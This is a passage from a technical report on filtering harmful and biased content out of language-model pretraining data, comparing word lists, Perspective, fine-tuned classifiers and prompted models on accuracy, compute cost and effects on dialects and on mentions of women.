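In practice the errors are related. The student's accuracy is 65% if every disagreement falls on a label the teacher got right, and 95% if every disagreement corrects a teacher's mistake. Agreement is the same in these two cases, so distinguishing them requires labels from another source.

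HarmFormer has had one such test, on 1,680 short texts that OpenAI published for testing moderation systems. Its F1 was 0.73, compared with 0.80 for the prompt that had supplied its labels. A drop of this size is plausible for such a small model, but the texts are sentences, so the result may not hold for the web pages HarmFormer is meant to judge.

The evidence for Celadon is weaker. Arnett and colleagues tested it against 133,000 labels from Llama, but checked Llama's prompt against only 15 passages annotated by people. Even if Llama had agreed with the annotators on all 15, it could be wrong on as many as 18% of texts, at 95% confidence. It disagreed on some of them, and the team had adjusted the prompt using the same passages. Llama was also very sensitive to any description of violence, a tendency that Celadon has presumably learned. They explain that they could not afford to have people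 verify the labels, and that using a model spared people from reading the material.

Idahl and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their test, which measures agreement with Gemini 3 Pro. They warn that high agreement could hide errors that all the models share.

Training on human labels instead may improve the classifier only slightly. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports an experiment on chatbot prompts that changed only the labels. Replacing a dataset's original labels with new human ones raised F1 from 0.800 to 0.811, and adding people's descriptions of the user's intent raised it to 0.822. A developer who can pay for only a thousand human labels should probably use them to choose the teacher and test the student.

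### Cascades

A cascade can reduce compute further or free some for a better final judgement. Suppose Celadon scores a billion documents and passes the most suspicious 5% to Llama. At the speeds given above, Celadon would take 833 GPU-hours and Llama 1,715, for a total of about 2,550, which is 7% of what Llama would need for the whole corpus. Arnett and colleagues built Celadon for this role. Llama processes the texts that Celadon flags and can still classify them as harmless.

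The best-documented cascade, from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), was designed to remove text that teaches biology relevant to biological weapons. Its first stage is a blocklist of 6,178 terms. Llama 3.3 70B extracted the terms from 15,231 scientific papers on the subject and then checked each term for relevance. The team dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology papers.

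Documents with fewer than two listed terms, which made up 91.58% of the 410 million pretraining documents, go straight into the corpus. The rest go to a fine-tuned version of ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that can take in up to 8,192 tokens at once. The filter splits longer documents and rejects a document if any piece scores above 0.0105. This threshold removed about 5% of the documents in the last phase of training. A classifier's score need not be a usable probability, as the low threshold illustrates.

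O'Brien and colleagues published the compute for each part of the work. The table gives it in units of 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations.

| Work | Operations (× 10¹⁸) |
|---|---|
| Labelling by Llama 3.3 70B | 44.5 |
| Writing synthetic training documents | 133 |
| Training the classifier | 6.1 |
| Classifying the escalated pretraining documents | 69.2 |
| Classifying the escalated documents from the last phase | 7.8 |
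| Total for filtering | 261 |
| Training the language model | 31,400 |

Filtering therefore adds 0.83% (261 / 31,400) to the training compute. Preparing data for the classifier used about two thirds of this. That part would not grow with the corpus, so the percentage should be lower for larger training runs.

Without the blocklist, the classifier would have processed every document and used roughly twelve times as much compute, but filtering would still have added only about 3.5% to the compute used for training. The real figure might be lower, since documents with two listed terms are probably longer than average. Running Llama 3.3 70B on the whole corpus would have taken more than twice as much compute as training the model.

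Counting operations also understates how much GPU time filtering took. Filtering ran for about a day and a half on 80 H100s, or 2,880 GPU-hours, while training took about 15,600, so filtering added about 18%. Small classifiers often use a GPU inefficiently, and the GPUs may have been idle during the word matching, which runs on ordinary processors. For a developer who rents GPUs by the hour, GPU-hours are the better basis for a budget.

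The price of a cascade is that no later stage ever sees what the first stage clears. In *Deep Ignorance*, that is about 375 million documents. The recall of the whole cascade is the product of two figures:

overall recall = recall of the blocklist × recall of the classifier on what it receives

If a blocklist catches 60% of harmful documents and the classifier catches 95% of those, the cascade catches 57% of all harmful documents, and a perfect classifier would raise that only to 60%.

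O'Brien and colleagues report a recall of 98% for their blocklist, but their test can't show how well it works on the web. The relevant documents in the test were 9,782 scientific papers and rewritten versions of papers, plus 1,027 web documents. The web documents came from those the blocklist had already escalated, so it could not miss any of them. The published rates imply about 194 misses whether or not the web documents are counted. The blocklist could miss a web page that explains the same biology in everyday words, and the test would not reveal it.

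A developer can check for harmful documents that the classifier missed by sampling the ones it cleared and having people or a strong model judge them. If none of 3,000 sampled documents is harmful, the true rate is probably below 0.1%. Among 375 million cleared documents, that could still mean up to 375,000 harmful ones. Whether this matters depends on the type of harm, since a few hundred thousand rude comments are less worrying than the same number of dangerous laboratory protocols.

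Blocklists suit virology because terms such as "phlebovirus" rarely appear in other text. Prejudice has no distinctive vocabulary, so a blocklist would miss a sentence about lovely neighbours who can't be trusted with money. For bias, the first stage should be a small classifier with a low threshold.

The full cascade wasn't always necessary either. For their main filtered models, O'Brien and colleagues deleted every pretraining document that the blocklist flagged, without running the classifier. They used the classifier only in the last phase, if at all, on 50 billion of the 550 billion training tokens. In that phase, it cleared nearly half of the documents it checked. Deleting everything flagged is simpler and leaves fewer harmful documents, and the team found that it did little damage to the models' general abilities.

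### Ready-made tools and what developers disclose

Instead of building all of this, a developer can use NeMo Curator, NVIDIA's toolkit for preparing training data, which splits a corpus across many GPUs and runs existing classifiers on it. NVIDIA's *Distributed Data Classification* lists classifiers for subject, quality, educational value and type of text, and one for detecting fine-tuning examples planted to corrupt a model. It also lists Aegis, a safety classifier that labels text as safe or assigns it to one of 13 risk categories. None of the listed classifiers is dedicated to bias.

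Aegis uses a version of Llama Guard with 7 billion parameters, and NVIDIA warns that it runs much more slowly than the toolkit's smaller classifiers. Aegis is also a guard model, so a developer should test it on web pages before using it to score a corpus. The toolkit accepts other classifiers that fit on one GPU, so a developer could add a student model trained on their own rubric.

Some corpora already have labels. Idahl and colleagues have released more than 3 billion document annotations, covering English and 14 other European languages. Each includes a five-level safety rating and records whether the document contains personal information. A developer can match the annotations to the documents and filter them without running any model. The team has not yet tested whether this filtering produces better models.

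Leading developers had disclosed little about their filters by August 2025. O'Brien and colleagues cite documents in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and others mention filtering pretraining data for harmful content. They found that none of these documents gave precise details of what the developer had filtered, how it had done so, how much it had removed, or how it had judged the result. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post on the same research, suggests competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits as reasons for secrecy about pretraining.

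The more recent *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) also describes safety filtering only briefly, without naming a classifier or threshold or giving the share of documents removed. The detailed accounts of scoring come mostly from research groups and open projects, whose models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

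## Accuracy compared with word lists and older filters

On labelled text, prompted models usually find much more harm than profanity checkers or Perspective do. The size of the lead depends on who labelled the text and how common harm is in the test. In *HateDay*, a large study, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested filters on random tweets instead of texts chosen for being harmful, and small prompted models did worse than Perspective in all eight languages.

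| Test | Texts | Source of the correct answers | Measure | Older filter | Prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues | Web pages | GPT-4o-mini, using the same prompt | Recall of pages scored 1 or more | Profanity checker, 3% | Qwen 2.5 7B, 89% |
| Mendu and colleagues | 491 web pages | Two experts | F1 | Perspective, 0.63 | GPT-4o, 0.83 |
| Mendu and colleagues | 1,680 short texts | OpenAI's published labels | F1 | Perspective, 0.66 | GPT-4o, 0.80 |
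| Atıl and colleagues | 982 short texts | Trained students | F1 | Perspective, 0.59 | GPT-4o, 0.77 |
| Tonneau and colleagues | 20,000 random English tweets | Three annotators per tweet | Average precision | Perspective, 10.1% | Llama 3.1 8B, 4.6% |

Each row uses a different measure, so the figures are comparable only within a row. All the prompted models in the table date from 2024, and current ones may do better.

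### When a model supplies the answers

The first row has the largest gap but is the weakest evidence. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score web pages with their safety prompt and treated its scores as correct. They then took the held-out pages that GPT-4o-mini scored at or above a given threshold and checked how many of them each filter also placed at or above it.

| Filter | Recall, score of 1 or more | Recall, score of 3 or more | F1 averaged over the six scores |
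|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity checker | 3% | 9% | none |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 10% | 26% | none |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 90% | 78% | 0.33 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, prompted | 89% | 52% | 0.35 |
| gte-base, fine-tuned | 77% | 68% | 0.41 |
| gte-large, fine-tuned | 89% | 66% | 0.45 |
| Qwen and gte-base, higher score of the two | 95% | 75% | 0.36 |

A profanity checker is not designed to flag most of what counts as unsafe in the first column of figures. A reference to alcohol scores 1, and financial advice without a disclaimer scores 2. The second column gives a fairer comparison, because a score of 3 requires something like a stereotype, sexual content or a mention of self-harm. Qwen still finds more than five times as many of these pages as the profanity checker.

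However, the test measures how closely each filter reproduces GPT-4o-mini's scores on one rubric. This favours Qwen, which was given the same prompt, and the fine-tuned classifiers, which were trained on GPT-4o-mini's scores. The profanity checker and Llama Guard use other definitions of harm.

A filter can also raise its recall by flagging too much. Maini and colleagues rejected Llama 3.1 8B because it gave 4s and 5s to harmless pages, yet it has the highest recall in the table for pages scored 3 or more. It ranks last only in the final column, which penalises false alarms.

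F1 can hide the same problem. On one set of requests in *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark for guard models, Llama Guard 2 flagged 90.3% of the unsafe requests and 90.3% of the safe ones, which is no better than flagging requests at random at that rate. Its F1 of 0.644 was still the second highest of 19 models. WildGuard flagged 40.3% of the unsafe requests and only 1.6% of the safe ones, but its F1 was lower, at 0.568.

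Circular evaluation, which means testing a filter against answers from the same system, is older than scoring prompts. Hartmann and colleagues trace it through a decade of research with Perspective. Some researchers used Perspective's scores to label training data, then tested the resulting classifiers against Perspective's scores. Others filtered a corpus with Perspective, then used it to grade the language model trained on that corpus. A model that had inherited Perspective's errors would do well on such a test. The results also depended on the version of Perspective. When researchers rescored a well-known toxicity benchmark with a later version, the ranking of its 37 language models changed.

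A scoring prompt has the same circularity problem as Perspective if it both filters the training data and judges the trained model. Mendu and colleagues' HAVOC benchmark gives a language model 10,376 passages from web pages to continue. Their Topical and Toxic Prompt labels the passages and also judges the continuations, 26.7% of which it rated harmful. A developer who filtered a corpus with this prompt and tested the trained model on HAVOC would miss any harm that the prompt fails to recognise. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels for new evaluations where possible. If a developer can't afford enough of them, a judge model from a different company with a separately written rubric would at least make some different mistakes.

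### Web pages labelled by experts

The best evidence that a scoring prompt works on training data comes from 491 pages that two experts labelled for Mendu and colleagues. GPT-4o with the Topical and Toxic Prompt found 79% of the toxic pages, and Perspective found 51%. The set contains at most 167 toxic pages, but a 28-point gap is too large to be due to chance.

GPT-4o caught more toxic pages than Perspective without flagging more harmless ones. For every 100 toxic pages in the set, GPT-4o flagged 79 of them and about 12 harmless pages, a precision of 0.87. Perspective flagged 51 toxic pages and about 13 harmless ones, a precision of 0.80.

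The prompt's accuracy varied a lot between types of harm.

| Type of harm | Toxic pages | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 41 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Illegal activities | 21 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 12 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Hate and violence | 43 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Ideological harm | 50 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Toxic in any category | – | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

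The overall F1 is higher than four of the five category scores because a toxic page still counts as correctly flagged when the model puts it in the wrong category. The overall score is therefore relevant to a developer who deletes every toxic page, but one who wants to treat the categories differently should expect the lower figures. The prompt missed 43% of the pages with ideological harm, such as health misinformation, which can be hard to recognise without knowing the facts.

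Jigsaw built Perspective to score rude comments, so it can miss harmful text that is not rude, such as a calm guide to buying drugs online. It has done badly on other tasks outside that scope. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of tweets by members of Congress in which Perspective's F1 against human judgements of incivility never exceeded 0.33 at any threshold. A developer choosing a filter still has to count such misses, but they are not evidence that Perspective is bad at detecting insults.

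The lead also applies only to GPT-4o with one particular prompt. With the same prompt, Gemini 2 Flash was practically level with Perspective, and two open models did far worse than both. The prompt tuning and the choice of pages favoured GPT-4o, so it would probably score somewhat below 0.83 on new pages. Mendu and colleagues mention a development set, but it isn't clear how separate it was from the pages used for the final scores.

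### Short texts labelled by people

Mendu and colleagues repeated the comparison on OpenAI's moderation test set, which *GSPR* (2025) describes as combining human annotations and model-generated data. GPT-4o and HarmFormer again beat the older filters. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.66 with its own categories, the same as Perspective. Its score rose to 0.68 when the team described OpenAI's categories in the prompt, and to 0.70 when they added two examples of each.

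This is useful support because GPT-4o had no part in choosing the texts and the team had not tuned the prompt on them. But the texts are sentences, which Perspective should score more accurately than long pages.

Atıl and colleagues ran a similar test on 982 short texts, most from social media and some written by a language model. They also tried reasoning models and trained two small classifiers on about 10,000 texts that the same students had labelled. The false positive rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

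| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "toxic" | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 100% |
| Perspective | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 75% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 33% |
| o4-mini, prompted, with reasoning | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 33% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 23% |

Perspective did worse than a program that labels every text toxic. Atıl and colleagues set its threshold at 0.20, the best value on a separate set of texts, and it flagged three quarters of the harmless test texts. Many of the test texts mention a minority group, and much of the harmful material is prejudice without swearing. Perspective is known to handle both poorly, so it would probably do better on ordinary comments.

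RoBERTa matched the best prompted model and raised fewer false alarms, much as fine-tuned classifiers did on Majumdar and colleagues' bias benchmark. However, RoBERTa had the advantage of learning from the same students who labelled the test set. The small differences among the top models mean little, because the students agreed with each other only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.56, compared with 0.77 for the experts who labelled web pages).

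### What these figures become in a real corpus

Nearly half of the texts in that test are toxic, and about 31% of those in OpenAI's are. In a corpus the share is closer to 3%, so the same filter has lower precision. Precision is r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b)), where r is recall, f is the false positive rate and b is the base rate. Suppose b is 3% and r is 81%, which was HarmFormer's recall on pages labelled by GPT-4o. If f is 1%, precision is 0.0243 / (0.0243 + 0.0097), or 71%. If f is 5%, precision is 0.0243 / (0.0243 + 0.0485), or 33%. In a million pages, the filter catches 24,300 harmful ones either way, but the number of harmless pages it discards rises from 9,700 to 48,500.

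A precision of 90% would require a false positive rate below 0.28%. Confirming a rate that low takes more than a thousand harmless pages with no false positives. The experts labelled only 491 pages, which is too few, and HarmFormer's much larger test set was labelled by a model rather than by people.

An average false positive rate can also hide where the errors fall. Suppose 3% of a corpus's pages are toxic, 7% are topical and the rest are unrelated to any harm. A filter with the same recall wrongly flags 20% of the topical pages and 0.1% of the unrelated ones. Its false positive rate is only 1.5% and its precision is 62%, but it removes a fifth of the corpus's neutral writing on suicide, racism and crime. Developers should therefore measure the false positive rate on topical pages separately.

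Changing the base rate can even reverse a ranking. The next table shows what the results on OpenAI's test set would be if 3% of the texts were harmful.

| Filter | Recall | False positive rate | F1 on the test | Precision at 3% | F1 at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the Topical and Toxic Prompt | 91% | 16% | 0.80 | 15% | 0.26 |
| HarmFormer | 84% | 21% | 0.73 | 11% | 0.19 |
| Llama Guard 3 with examples | 78% | 20% | 0.70 | 11% | 0.19 |
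| Perspective | 55% | 5% | 0.66 | 24% | 0.33 |

Perspective goes from last place to first because it raises the fewest false alarms, although it still misses almost half of the harm. It isn't necessarily the better filter for a corpus, because its false positive rate on the expert-labelled web pages was about the same as GPT-4o's, and the harmless texts in OpenAI's set are probably harder to judge than typical web pages. Still, a developer could not have chosen correctly between the filters from F1 scores alone. They would need the false positive rate on their own kind of document, which papers often leave out.

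Tonneau and colleagues avoided the problem by testing on a random sample. They took 240,000 tweets posted on September 21, 2022, in twelve sets of 20,000, one for each of eight languages and each of four English-speaking countries. Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. On average, 0.7% were hateful.

Average precision is calculated by ranking texts by score and averaging the precision at different levels of recall. A random ranking would score about the same as the base rate, which here is the share of texts that are hate speech. Averaged over models, languages and countries, the filters' average precision was 9.4% on the random tweets, 40% on existing academic datasets and 87.2% on HateCheck, a suite of short test sentences. The filters scored lower on the random tweets than on the academic datasets partly because the tweets contain a much smaller share of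 hate speech. Even so, no filter exceeded 50% in both precision and recall on any set of random tweets.

The false alarms were often close to hate speech. About a third of the 50 tweets that the best filters ranked as most hateful were offensive but attacked no group. Other false alarms quoted someone else's hate speech, which also causes the Topical and Toxic Prompt to misjudge news reports. One tweet called emigration a catastrophe, and changing a letter or two would have made it hateful.

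Perspective scored higher than both prompted models on all twelve sets. For French tweets, the gap was 37.7% to 7.3%. The prompted models were Llama 3.1 8B and Aya 23 8B, chosen partly because they were cheap to run, and nobody tuned a prompt for them as Mendu and colleagues did for GPT-4o. The measure may also have lowered their scores, since it rewards fine distinctions that a model answering only yes or no can't make. Still, the result suggests that using a small model with a short prompt to save money risks lower accuracy than Perspective provides.

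### Correcting an estimate of how much is harmful

Developers also use filters to estimate how much of a corpus is harmful. The share that a filter flags is a biased estimate, because it includes false alarms and leaves out misses:

flagged share = r·b + f·(1 − b)

Solving for the base rate gives the correction:

b = (flagged share − f) / (r − f)

If a filter with a recall of 81% and a false positive rate of 5% flags 7.3% of a corpus, the corrected share is (0.073 − 0.05) / (0.81 − 0.05), or 3.0%, less than half of what the filter flagged. The result is very sensitive to the false positive rate. A true rate of 4% would give 4.3%, and a rate of 6% would give 1.7%. A negative result means that the false positive rate was measured on documents unlike those in the corpus.

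Mendu and colleagues estimated that 2.1 to 4.1% of web pages are toxic by running their prompt on a million pages from each corpus and reporting the share it labelled toxic. The table shows these figures corrected for a recall of 79% and three possible false positive rates.

| Corpus | Labelled toxic | Corrected, f = 0.3% | Corrected, f = 1% | Corrected, f = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 4.8% | 4.0% | 2.7% |
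| C4 | 2.1% | 2.3% | 1.4% | 0.1% |

The lowest rate is probably closest to the true one. On the expert-labelled set, the prompt wrongly flagged around 6% of the harmless pages, but most of the harmless pages in that set had some connection with a harm. According to the team's first prompt, only about 5% of random pages have any such connection. If the errors are confined to pages with that connection, the rate over all pages is about 0.05 × 0.06, or 0.3%, and the published figures need little correction. That is a guess, though, and if the rate were 2%, almost everything flagged in C4 would be a false alarm.

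A simpler way to estimate the share of harmful pages is to have people label a random sample. If they find 30 harmful pages in 1,000, the share is 3%, give or take about one percentage point, without any correction for a model's errors. The labeling is tedious, but it also produces a fair sample of harmless pages for measuring the false positive rate.

### When a word list is enough

*A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) lists domain blocklists and keyword rules among the most widely adopted ways to clean training data, but notes that they can remove a lot of data by accident. These filters need no GPU and give the same answer on any computer at any time. A scoring prompt is only as repeatable as the model behind it. Hartmann and colleagues point out that OpenAI's moderation service offers a model name that always points to the latest version, so the same text may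 get a different result next month. An open model at a fixed version comes closer to the stability of a word list.

Anyone can also inspect a word list and repair it. Stranisci and Hardmeier applied two lists to sentences from Common Crawl that name a known person. The most frequent matches from the Shutterstock list were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". Dick is also a first name, so a list that ignores capital letters will flag some sentences just for naming a man. The five most frequent matches from the other list, a refined version of the hate-speech vocabulary HateBase, include "married to". A developer can delete that entry in a few seconds. If a neural classifier wrongly flagged wedding announcements, finding out why would take much longer.

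Older learned filters lack this advantage, and they differ widely in what they flag as harmful. In the same samples, Perspective flagged 459 sentences, *profanity-check* 2,155, and a classifier used for Dolma, an open corpus, 2,649. *profanity-check* flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the Dolma classifier flagged. Stranisci and Hardmeier had no human labels, so the figures can't show which filter was right, but two accurate filters of the same kind of content would overlap much more.

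They also tested filters that keep pages resembling good writing, which some developers have relied on to remove harmful text as a side effect. One that favoured text similar to Wikipedia removed 15% of all sentences but only about 10% of those the harm filters had flagged, which is less than deleting the same number of sentences at random would have removed.

The corpora that Mendu and colleagues scored give indirect evidence of how well word lists work on whole pages, because C4's developers had already applied the Shutterstock list. Mendu and colleagues' prompt labelled 2.2% of Common Crawl pages as toxic for sexual content, compared with 0.5% of C4 pages. For the other four categories combined, the shares were about 2.1% and 1.9%. C4 differs from the Common Crawl sample in other ways, including its age and quality rules, but the pattern is what one would expect if a list made up mostly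 of sexual words removed most of the pornography and little of the other harmful content.

A word list can do better on a narrow subject with its own vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues made a blocklist for biology relevant to biological weapons, keeping a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences in their labelled papers were in the dangerous ones. In their test, the list found 98% of the relevant documents, with a precision of 58%.

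The list's precision fell to 44% when the team added web pages, but that test was unfair to the list because the team had drawn those pages from ones it had already flagged. The pretraining corpus gives a better idea of the false alarms. The list flagged 8.42% of the documents, but a fine-tuned classifier that then checked the flagged documents, with its threshold at 0.5, would have removed only 0.94% of the corpus. If the classifier was right, about eight in nine of the list's flags were false alarms.

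O'Brien and colleagues could accept that because they wanted a model ignorant of one part of biology, and losing an extra 7% of documents did little harm. The second stage, a classifier, made little difference to scores on questions about the dangerous subject. A model trained on unfiltered data averaged 39.7%, compared with 29.9% when the data was filtered with the list alone and 30.5% with the list and the classifier. Filtering with the list alone lowered general knowledge scores by about half a percentage point.

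The same trade-off would be a poor choice for hate speech, because the false alarms would be histories of slavery, hate-crime reports and people's accounts of abuse, which a developer has good reason to keep. For pornography, known malicious websites or a technical subject, a developer should try a list first and use a language model only if the list falls short.

No published study appears to run a word list and a prompted model on the same web pages with human labels. Maini and colleagues included a profanity checker, but the labels they tested against came from a model. Mendu and colleagues had expert labels but tested no word list. They have released their labelled pages, so a program could check them against the Shutterstock list in seconds. Once Jigsaw closes Perspective, nobody will be able to run it on new texts. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million texts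 from 77 public datasets, so researchers can still use those texts to compare new filters with it.

### Other languages and disguised words

Almost all of the evidence on web pages comes from English text. Mendu and colleagues studied only English pages and left other languages for future work. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test of Perspective in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97. With a threshold of 0.7, a filter would remove the English insult and keep the Hindi one.

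On the random tweets, the best filter for each language had a mean average precision of 23.1% across the five European languages and 9.3% across Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. These figures somewhat overstate the difference in skill, because hate speech was rarer in some of the sets and that alone lowers average precision. Prompted models did not close the gap. In Arabic, Llama 3.1 8B scored 1.2% and Perspective scored 10.2%.

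A filter's accuracy can differ widely between countries that share a language. Perspective scored 42.9% on tweets from India but 8.6% on tweets from Nigeria, where an openly available hate-speech classifier scored 30.9%. Local training data can evidently matter more than a model's size or fame.

Many datasets for other languages are unreliable. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026) notes that researchers often collect them by searching social media for keywords. This over-represents some kinds of hate, such as attacks on migrants, and under-represents others, such as caste hatred in Indian languages. A filter can then look equally accurate in two languages because both tests contain mostly obvious cases.

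A word list that looks for exact matches misses misspellings such as "p0rn" unless it includes them. Mendu and colleagues say that adversarial wording can mislead Perspective too. Language models have seen many misspellings and probably recognise the common ones, but none of these comparisons reports a separate score for disguised text. The problem is likely to be smaller in a training corpus than on a social network, since most people who write web pages are not trying to evade a filter. It would matter most for forum posts, whose writers may have been trying to avoid a moderator.

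## Whose writing is wrongly flagged or removed

A filter that removes attacks on a group can also remove writing by and about the group's members. A man describing the insults he has received for being gay uses the same words as the people who insulted him, and friends may greet each other with a slur that would be an attack from a stranger. A filter that relies on such words makes many of its mistakes on text from the people it is meant to protect. The corpus then contains less of their writing, which can make the data less fair.

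Learned filters can acquire this fault from their training labels. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of research on automated moderation, explains that a group's name becomes a false signal of toxicity if it appears disproportionately in abusive examples. Annotators can also misjudge a dialect. The review cites 2019 work by Sap and colleagues on African American English, a dialect with its own grammatical rules that many African Americans speak. Models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect offensive. When the researchers told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators called it offensive significantly less often, so the labels were part of the problem.

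### What the C4 word list removed

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* compared C4 with a version made without the word list. The researchers estimated each document's dialect with a program developed from 60 million tweets and US census data.

| Most likely dialect | Documents removed by the word list |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
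| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

After filtering, the program classed 97.8% of the remaining documents as White-aligned and 0.07% as African American English.

The researchers also measured which identities the list affected most. For each identity, they compared how often a mention and a removal occurred together with how often they would if the two were unrelated:

score = log( p(mentioned and removed) / (p(mentioned) × p(removed)) )

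Words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", scored higher than words for race or ethnicity. The researchers read a sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They judged 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" to be non-offensive or non-sexual, and several were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the sample was text the list was meant to remove, but a developer who used the list would still lose a good deal of ordinary writing about gay people.

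The dialect figures are less certain than they look. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used the same dialect program on C4 and had three native speakers of African American English read some of the documents it picked out. The readers found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the documents to which the program gave a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, but in only 23.0% of those above 0.9. Many of the documents without these features were lists of search terms and artists' names. Nearly 15% of the documents the program found in the unfiltered version of C4 overlapped substantially with hip hop lyrics.

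The 42% removal rate therefore partly reflects song lyrics and spam. Counts from Deas and colleagues imply a similar rate of 37%, compared with about 8% for all documents. The list clearly removes a much larger share of text that resembles African American English than of text overall, but nobody has measured how much of African Americans' everyday writing it removes.

The word list removed many texts that the native speakers considered unsuitable, but they still judged 28.9% of the remaining texts in the dialect inappropriate for a language model to generate and 24.5% likely to reinforce stereotypes.

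Newer filters have a similar tendency. Deas and colleagues ran 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality, including language models used as judges, on web pages from another corpus. Thirteen gave lower average scores to text in African American English than to text in the English associated with white Americans. We can't tell from these averages how many documents each filter would remove at a particular threshold.

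### Seven filters and the people they removed

Stranisci and Hardmeier studied the problem by looking at the people mentioned on web pages. They first read 55 technical reports on English language models and their training data, and sorted the approaches to harmful content into eight strategies.

| Strategy | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Uses only trusted collections, such as Wikipedia and books | BERT |
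| Document seeding | Selects pages by a rule of thumb, such as links with three upvotes on Reddit | GPT-3 |
| Quality-based | Removes pages that differ too much from a set of good ones | GLaM |
| Toxicity classifier | Removes pages that a learned filter flags | OLMo |
| Rule-based | Removes text that contains listed words | T5 |
| Address blocklist | Removes pages from listed websites | Falcon |
| Human in the loop | Has people choose the sources or label examples | BLOOM |
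| Safety policy | Relies on the developer's own policy, often with few details | Gemini |

The survey found no mention of a strategy for ten more models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3. It describes a decline in openness after a wave of detailed documentation around 2021, as most developers shifted their attention to making models safe after pretraining and published little about their filters. It names the developers of the Dolma corpus as a notable exception because they checked how their toxicity classifier treated different dialects of English.

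Stranisci and Hardmeier then tested seven filters on five samples from Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 English documents. A program found people's names in the text and matched them with a database, built from Wikidata, that records the gender and origin of 10.8 million people. Each sample contained about 128,000 mentions. The researchers divided these into four groups: Western men, Western women, and what they call post-colonial men and post-colonial women. The post-colonial groups include minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows the share of mentions that each filter removed. The last column is calculated from the published averages. Women's share before filtering was 21.5%.

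| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women | Women's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 21.2% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 21.4% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 21.5% |
| Dolma classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 21.4% |
| *profanity-check* | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% | 21.4% |
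| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% | 22.1% |
| Similarity to pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% | 24.7% |

All five filters for harmful content removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men, and *profanity-check* removed Western women at about four times the rate of Western men. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that such filters systematically increase the underrepresentation of women. But the effect is small. No filter for harmful content lowered women's share of mentions by more than about 0.3 percentage points, while men already had nearly four fifths of the mentions before filtering. For Perspective, the difference between Western women and Western men is about four mentions per sample.

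The occupations of the removed people explain part of the pattern. The removed men's occupations resembled those in the whole sample. Among the Western women removed, the most common occupation was "pornographic actor", which was not among the five most common for Western women before filtering. "Model" was similarly prominent among the post-colonial women removed. The filters were partly removing sexual content, as intended, and women appear more often in such content. The researchers acknowledge that this isn't necessarily bad, though it still changes which women appear in the training data.

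The two filters based on similarity to good writing removed more men, but they are poor at finding harmful content, so they are not a remedy. The test also covers only people with an entry in Wikidata, which has more men and more Westerners, so it can't detect when a filter removes a page that an unknown woman wrote about her own life. None of the seven filters tested was a prompted language model.

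### How prompted models respond to dialect and names

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested whether prompted models have the same problem. The tests ran between January and March 2026 on 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.

For the dialect experiment, Törnberg wrote 15 short introductions and 20 messages in standard American English, then produced a second version of each in African American English. The second versions kept the same content but used up to nine documented features of the dialect, such as "ain't" and the omission of "is". Törnberg had the models answer yes-or-no questions about each text without telling them its dialect. The gap is the share of yes answers for the African American English versions minus the share for the standard versions.

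| Question | Average gap, in percentage points | Models with a gap in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77.4 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | −68.8 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable | −30.5 | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent | −17.9 | 16 of 19 |
| Angry | +15.3 | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic | +9.1 | 18 of 19 |

The toxicity gap is the most relevant to a safety filter. The models called the African American version toxic about nine more times per 100 judgements than the other version. The messages all expressed confrontation or frustration, so they were closer to the borderline than most web pages. The gap would probably be smaller for a recipe or a football report. The much larger gap for "educated speaker" is a concern for developers who also score pages for educational value, because a page could pass the safety filter but fail the quality filter over its grammar.

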